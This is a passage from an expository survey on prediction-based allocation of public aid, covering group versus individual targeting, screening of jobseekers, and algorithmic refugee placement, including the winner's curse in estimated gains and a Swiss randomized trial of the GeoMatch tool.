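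Suppose that staff cannot leave anyone out, and that the shares above 1 − δ are evenly spaced around an average of ρ. With M groups of equal size and a budget that could treat K of them, targeting groups is at least as good whenever

p/B ≥ ρ × [1 − g(M − K)/(M − 1)]

where g measures inequality between groups. It is 0 when all groups are alike and 1 when the best-off members make up none of the neediest group.

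For example, take five schools with 100 pupils each. Half of all pupils need help, and the others would gain nothing from it. Treating one pupil costs 1.

| Pupils in need at each school | Budget | In need and treated, random choice | In need and treated, school targeting | Most that perfect predictions can cost and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 10% of budget |
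| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 300 | 150 | 210 | 30% of budget |
| 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40% of budget |
| 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 | 300 | 150 | 165 | 45% of budget |

When schools are unequal and the budget is small, the agency can spend everything at the neediest school and waste little. With a larger budget, it must also spend at schools where fewer pupils need help, so predictions become more valuable. If staff can also leave out the best-off 30% of pupils at each school, school targeting in the top row reaches 100 pupils in need, and even free, perfect predictions could not improve on that.

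Shirali and colleagues also tried the model on American school districts, using household income as the measure of welfare. Targeting districts worked better in the Los Angeles area and New York State, while targeting individuals worked better in Utah, where districts are more equal. These results assume that predictions use 20% of the budget and that staff can leave out the best-off 30%. Both assumptions favor targeting districts. A state that already holds records on every pupil could probably make predictions for much less.

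### Evictions in St. Louis

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, object that staff who can leave out the best-off people are already targeting individuals. They studied a case where staff cannot do this, in which outreach workers knock on doors to offer help to tenants at risk of eviction. The workers can visit every property in the neighborhoods with the most evictions or only the properties that a model predicts are high risk. The comparison accounts for the extra travel between neighborhoods needed to visit selected properties.

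Targeting properties found more evictions than targeting neighborhoods in almost every comparison, even though St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States and targeting neighborhoods might be expected to work well there. In St. Louis County, 24.7% of high-risk properties had an eviction over three months, compared with 0.5% of the others. If a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30%, then with a budget large enough to visit every property in three neighborhoods, targeting properties would prevent an expected 67 evictions in the county, compared with 12 for targeting neighborhoods.

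The 30% is an assumption that favors individual predictions, because it makes the benefit of a visit proportional to risk. But the difference in risk is also much larger than in Wisconsin. Most properties are unlikely to have an eviction even in the worst neighborhoods, so visiting every property there wastes most of the effort. Segregation by race or income does not guarantee that the risk an agency cares about is equally concentrated.

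### Paying to measure need

In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026), the agency has to pay to learn who needs aid, for instance by running a survey. Let s be the share of the population that the budget could treat, ρ the share who do not need aid, and G the Gini index of inequality between groups, which is 0 when all groups are alike. In large populations, measuring individuals gives a better worst-case guarantee than targeting groups only if

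cost of measuring one person / cost of treating one person < s × h/(1 − h), with h = ρ(1 − G)

and the left side is also below 1 − s. If half the population needs aid and the budget could treat a fifth of it, measuring a person must cost less than 16% of treating one when G is 0.1, and less than 9% when G is 0.4.

A model that predicts need from existing records can do better than this, because the agency only has to measure enough people to train it. But group averages still have an advantage when individual outcomes are hard to predict, since chance differences between people largely cancel out in a big group. Jacobsen and Kohli also find that strict privacy protection, which limits how much the allocation reveals about any one person, barely affects which approach is better in large populations.

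*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that an agency's ability to improve welfare can decline while it waits for more data, even as its individual predictions become more accurate. Inequality again makes this decline more likely.

### Better predictions or more places

An agency that does use individual predictions can spend extra money on improving them or on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two by asking what share of the worst-off people an agency finds. If true outcomes and prediction errors are normal, this share is

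Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); R)/β

where β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off, α is the share the agency can screen, and R is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with that correlation are both below the given values.

Suppose β and α are both 15%, and the predictions explain 15% of the variance in outcomes, so R² = 0.15. The agency finds 32% of the worst-off, compared with 15% if it screened people at random. Raising R² to 0.25 would increase this to 38%, while screening 25% of the population would increase it to 47%. The extra screening adds about 2.3 times as much as the better predictions, so it is the better investment if it costs less than 2.3 times as much.

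Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this figure the prediction-access ratio. For small improvements of equal size in α and R², they find that the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no larger than β. Improving predictions helps more than adding places when the existing predictions are almost useless, or when they are nearly perfect and the agency has just enough places for everyone in need.

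They tested these ideas on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The model had an R² of 0.15. Screening the 10% of cases with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%, which is better than the normal formula implies. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

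These figures measure how many people an agency finds, but not whether it helps them, and they leave out any harm from screening people who turn out not to need help. If each screening leads to an expensive program, extra places can cost far more than a better model. But a complicated model may add little over a simple one. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off jobseekers than the full model, and an office could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people.

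## Placing refugees by predicted employment

A refugee agency usually has to place every family it receives, so predictions can determine where each family goes but not whether it gets help. In the United States, resettlement agencies divide arriving families among local offices. In Switzerland, the federal government spreads refugees across 26 cantons, roughly in proportion to each canton's population. Traditionally, neither country estimated where a particular family would be most likely to find work.

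### From predictions to placements

In January 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed doing this in three steps.

1. For each location, train a model on the refugees who went there in the past, predicting employment from characteristics such as nationality, language, age and sex. Then apply every location's model to each new arrival.
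2. Combine the predictions for a family's members into one score per location, such as the chance that at least one of them finds work. If two adults have chances of 30% and 20%, and these are independent, the family's score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.
3. Find the assignment with the highest total score that sends no location more families than it has places for.

The last step needs an optimizer because families compete for places. Suppose two towns have one place each. The first family scores 60% in town A and 50% in town B, while the second scores 55% in A and 20% in B. Sending the first family to its better town leaves B for the second and gives a total of 80%, but swapping them gives 105%.

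It helps to split each score into three parts:

score of family i at location j = aᵢ + bⱼ + wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is how employable the family is anywhere, bⱼ is how good the location is for everyone, and wᵢⱼ is how well the two suit each other. If every place must be filled, the a's and b's add up to the same total under any assignment. Better matching can therefore raise employment only through w. Bansak and colleagues found an example of w in Switzerland, where speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

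Real agencies also have to place families before they know who will arrive next. In *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, Bansak and Paulson (2020) propose a method that simulates future arrivals and reserves scarce places for the families likely to need them most. Predicted employment under this method is nearly as high as under an optimizer that knows all the arrivals in advance.

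### The first reported gains

In 2018, Bansak and colleagues tested their method on past arrivals. For the United States, they had records of 33,782 working-age refugees and hypothetically reassigned 919 who had arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family ties that fixed their destination. About 34% of the 919 had been working after 90 days. The models predicted 48% under the new assignment, a relative gain of about 41%. Of 888 people who reached Switzerland in 2013, 15% were employed in their third year. The models predicted 26% under the new assignment, a relative gain of about 73%.

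HIAS, another American resettlement agency, began using a similar tool called Annie MOORE in May 2018. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 498 refugees who had arrived in 2017. The model was a LASSO regression, which shrinks weak effects to zero. It predicted that 157.9 of these people would find work where HIAS had sent them, and 159 did. Under the optimized assignment it predicted 213, a gain of 35%. Most versions of the test gave gains between 22% and 38%, but requiring an average of at least three people per family at every office reduced the gain to between 7% and 12%.

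Both studies estimated these gains from predictions by the same models used to choose the new placements, because nobody knows whether a refugee who went to Ohio would have found work in Texas.

### Why the best-looking location disappoints

Suppose a refugee has a 40% chance of finding work in each of ten locations, and the agency's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The agency picks the location with the highest estimate. The chance that all ten errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰, so the largest error has density

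10 × Φ(x)⁹ × φ(x)

and its average is 1.54. The chosen location therefore has an average estimate of 55.4%. The agency would report a gain of 15.4 points, or about 38%, when the true gain is zero.

This is the winner's curse. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest one favors locations whose estimates happen to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called the same problem the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In their example with three equally good options, recounted in the forum entry *optimizer's curse*, the overestimate was 0.85 standard errors. It grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.0 standard errors with 26.

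The overestimate is smaller when the options truly differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm with corrected simulations. With two options, it is

√2 × σ × φ(Δ/(√2 × σ))

where Δ is the difference between their true values. This comes to 0.56σ when the options are equal and 0.21σ when they are two standard errors apart, because the better option then usually wins on merit.

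Limits on places reduce the curse but don't remove it. If two refugees are sent to two towns with one place each, there are only two possible assignments. Each assignment's predicted total contains two independent errors, so the higher total is too high by √2 × 0.56σ on average, or 0.40σ per refugee.

In these examples the agency loses nothing by following its estimates, because the locations are equally good. It can lose when some locations are worse and have noisier estimates. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) argues that for some groups of arrivals, matching would have produced less employment than the agency's old policy. The paper proposes taking a past group whose placements and outcomes are known, and changing the predictions just enough that the best matching for that group is no worse than what the agency did. In simulations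 with synthetic refugees, this made harmful placements less likely.

Posterior means computed from the right prior would all be 40% in the ten-location example, so the agency would report no gain.

### Why a second model may repeat the error

Evaluating the assignment with the estimates that produced it gives the same inflated 55.4%. Retraining the model on resampled versions of the same data (bootstrapping) does not fix this. If refugees who went to one town happened to be lucky, most resampled datasets also contain those lucky refugees, so the new estimates scatter around 55.4%, not around 40%. Ahani and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found that expected employment stayed within 2% of the original figure in almost every scenario. Stability under resampling cannot rule out that uncertainty inflated the gains, although they took it as evidence that it had not.

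A second model trained on a separate set of refugees solves the problem in the ten-location example. Its errors are independent of the first model's, so its estimate for the chosen location averages 40%. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this approach can fail, because two models can share the same systematic error.

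One of their examples has two locations, A and B, and a single characteristic x, such as a language score, that averages zero across refugees. The true outcome is bx in both locations, for some positive b, so placement makes no difference. But the agency has sent nearly everyone to B, so the data give strong evidence that x matters in B and little evidence about whether it matters in A. Ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large coefficients, then attributes half the effect, b/2, to x in both locations and the other half to x in B only.

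The model therefore predicts bx in B and only bx/2 in A. For people with negative x, A looks better, and the optimizer sends them there. The average predicted gain is

b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.20b

and the true gain is zero. A second ridge regression on new data would split the effect in the same way and confirm the false gain. Both models would also pass an ordinary accuracy test, since almost everyone in the test data went to B, where the predictions are right.

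Shrinkage causes the error here by moving the estimates toward the wrong target. If the penalty applied only to the difference between A and B, the model would attribute the whole effect to x everywhere and predict no gain from matching.

A model that is too simple can have the same effect even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, an outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment up to 99% of the maximum, then falls abruptly to zero. A straight line through the origin explains 96% of the variation, but someone using it to choose a dose would pick the maximum, where the line predicts nearly the best possible outcome and the real outcome is zero.

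### Sixty percent gains from nothing

Bastani and colleagues then built an artificial version of the American refugee data in which matching could not help. They gave each simulated refugee characteristics in the proportions that the 2018 study had reported, and assigned them at random to 43 locations of realistic sizes. The chance of employment was

½ × (an effect of the refugee's characteristics) + ½ × (an effect of the location)

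There is no w in this formula, so every assignment that fills the same places has the same expected employment.

In each test they trained a model on 33,000 refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 new ones, and calculated the gain from the model's own predictions. They repeated this 250 times for each of three kinds of model. With the 2018 study's method, the predicted gains were around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published studies had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

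The boosted decision trees used in the 2018 study gave the largest false gains, and the LASSO model and a type of random forest gave moderate ones. This order changed in other versions of the simulation. Bootstrapping did not reduce the LASSO model's false gain, and the boosted trees' false gain shrank but remained large. Bootstrapping removed most of the random forest's false gain in this version, but not in every version.

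The simulation shows that the method can estimate a large gain where none exists. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the gains in the real data were false, because they chose to simulate a world without w. Their criticism also applies well beyond refugees. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision.

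### Checking the gains against actual outcomes

An analyst can avoid relying on the model by using the outcomes of refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm recommends. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) averages these outcomes, weighting each person by 1/π, where π is the chance that the agency would have sent that person there. The weights compensate for how rarely people recommended for small locations went to them.

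The method is unbiased in large samples if the chances are correct and placements did not depend on unrecorded traits, but it discards most of the data. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. ASSURE would discard nobody, but boosted trees do not provide the standard errors it needs.

Augmented IPW, or AIPW, makes better use of the data by starting with the model's predictions and then correcting them. For each person it calculates

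prediction at the recommended location + (actual outcome − prediction)/π

including the second term only for people who match, and averages the results over everyone. If the model predicts 50% employment under the new assignment but matched refugees do 8 points worse than predicted, the estimate is about 42%. With correct chances, a bad model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the 2018 study's researchers before publishing it, and the researchers replied in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They reevaluated the American placements with IPW, AIPW and AIPW-local, a variant that replaces π with the share of people recommended for each location who went there. They first used the models and assignments from the 2018 study, which covered arrivals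 from late 2015 to the third quarter of 2016. They then trained new models and reassigned all of the agency's 2016 arrivals, both together and one family at a time. The table shows the gains over the actual employment rate of about 34%, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Evaluation | 2018 study's assignments | New models, all families together | New models, one family at a time |
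|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| AIPW-local | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |

They also tried combining small locations and estimating π from refugees' characteristics. They report 30 estimated gains from the three methods, all positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the 30 intervals extend below zero, and a seventh starts at zero. The estimates reuse many of the same refugees, so they are not independent evidence.

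Bansak and colleagues find no evidence that the winner's curse produced the original gains. The estimates make a true gain of zero unlikely, but they are too imprecise to rule out substantial exaggeration. For the 2018 assignments, a true gain of 6 points, less than half of what the model predicted, is well within all three intervals. The results also depend on the assumption that American placement officers did not use unrecorded information about people's job prospects. The researchers believe they did not, based on the data and conversations with the agency.

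They attribute the good agreement to shrinkage already built into the models' predictions. Regularized trees tend to understate how much a refugee's prospects differ between locations, which can offset the winner's curse. The new models were Bayesian and produced posterior means, which stay right on average after selection if the prior is reasonable. Regularization can make w look either larger or smaller than it is, so it can hide part of a real gain, as this explanation implies, or create a false one, as in Bastani and colleagues' example.

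### A randomized trial in Switzerland

Only an experiment could show what happens when an agency acts on the predictions. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) reports that matching raised employment in the first randomized trial of the method. The trial covered 2,000 cases, each a family or a person arriving alone, that the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration placed between January 2020 and June 2023. These cases contained 2,156 adults, mostly young men. Just over half of the adults came from Afghanistan and about a quarter from Turkey.

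A computer randomly assigned each case either a recommendation from a matching tool called GeoMatch or a canton drawn at random. The comparison group therefore followed a no-data rule, which approximated the government's usual procedure. Placement officers saw both kinds of recommendation in the same format, without knowing which was which, and followed about 97% of them. Both groups had the same number of places in each canton for each origin group, so GeoMatch could not do better by sending more people to cantons with more jobs. The trial therefore measured only gains from w, in the notation above.

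The main outcome was the share of months worked in the first three years, averaged over the adults in each case. Effects are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Random placement | Effect of GeoMatch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months worked, all cases | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Share of months worked, 2022–2023 placements | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| An adult working in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
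| An adult kept one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
| An adult worked at any point | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

The main effect is a 10% increase, or about 0.8 extra months of work over three years. It only just reaches statistical significance, and when the researchers count individual adults instead of cases, the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.0 points. The larger effect in month 36 suggests that the benefit grows, but the researchers had not specified that outcome in advance. The team that designed GeoMatch also ran the trial, but random assignment, blinding and government employment records limit how far this could have influenced the result.

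Bansak and colleagues estimate that by using the tool, the government gains about 1,300 Swiss francs per adult from lower support payments and higher taxes and contributions, after subtracting operating costs of 50 francs. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the tool and the wages that refugees keep.

The benefit differed by year of placement. In 2020 and 2021 the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the effect for 2022–2023 was 4.6 points larger than for the earlier placements (p = 0.039, or 0.070 without adjusting for refugees' characteristics). The likely reason is the COVID-19 pandemic, when restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs, were closed or barely hiring. GeoMatch's predictions of which cantons suited which refugees were based on data from earlier years. It still sent people to the cantons it ranked highest for them, but among the better-ranked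 half of cantons, a higher rank was hardly associated with more employment until the later placements. The researchers had warned of this problem, but they had not planned the comparison by year. Other changes over the period could also have contributed.

Shrinking the estimates to account for sampling noise would not have solved the pandemic problem. The relationship between refugees and cantons had changed, so even precise estimates from the old data could have been wrong.

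The trial also gives a rough check on the original Swiss prediction of an 11-point gain in third-year employment. The closest measure in the trial, individual employment in month 36, rose by 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5), less than half as much. The winner's curse could explain part of the gap, as could differences between the two exercises. The trial covered different refugees, placed cases one at a time and used fewer characteristics. Unlike the original test, it also kept the mix of origin groups fixed in every canton, so GeoMatch could change which Afghans went to Geneva but not how many.

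A fairer comparison uses GeoMatch's predictions for the placements it actually produced. For 2022–2023, these implied a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, and the measured gain was 3.9. This suggests that the model did not overestimate the benefit in those years, though the interval is too wide to be sure. During the pandemic, it predicted a gain that did not appear.

The trial shows that acting on predictions can work better than ignoring them, even when the predictions use little information. The Swiss records contained nothing about education, work experience or knowledge of the local language. The trial does not show that past data would have revealed the size of the benefit, or that American agencies would gain as much. It measured only employment, and neither group's placements took account of where refugees wanted to live.

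### Would more shrinkage have helped?

GeoMatch followed the plug-in rule, but its boosted trees had already shrunk the predictions somewhat, as XGBoost did in the cash-transfer simulation. The trial did not test placements based on predictions that were shrunk further, so it does not show whether those placements would have worked better.

Shrinking every prediction in the same proportion would leave the best assignment unchanged, just as it leaves a ranking unchanged. Shrinkage can change placements only if it shrinks the predictions for some cantons or refugees more than for others.

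The case for shrinkage is strongest in small cantons. GeoMatch trained a separate model for each canton, and the official quotas send 17.9% of asylum seekers to Zurich but only 0.2% to Appenzell Innerrhoden. Out of 20,000 past refugees, Zurich's model could be trained on about 3,600 and Appenzell Innerrhoden's on about 40. With so few people, chance alone could make Appenzell Innerrhoden look unusually good for some refugees and bad for others. Shrinking its w's strongly toward zero would keep its few places from going to people who only appear to suit it.

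The possible benefit is limited, however, because the seven cantons with quotas below 1% together receive only 3.4% of placements. Medium-sized cantons could add to the benefit, but their models are less noisy. Richer data or looser rules on origin groups might well matter more. Bansak and colleagues cite earlier research which found that refugees were more than twice as likely to work in their first five years if they were placed on the side of Switzerland's French–German language border that matched their language.

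A direct test would be difficult. If better shrinkage raised the share of months worked by another half a point, a large improvement on 2.2, an experiment would need about 75,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, given the precision of the Swiss trial. It could need far fewer if it enrolled only families whom the two methods would send to different cantons.
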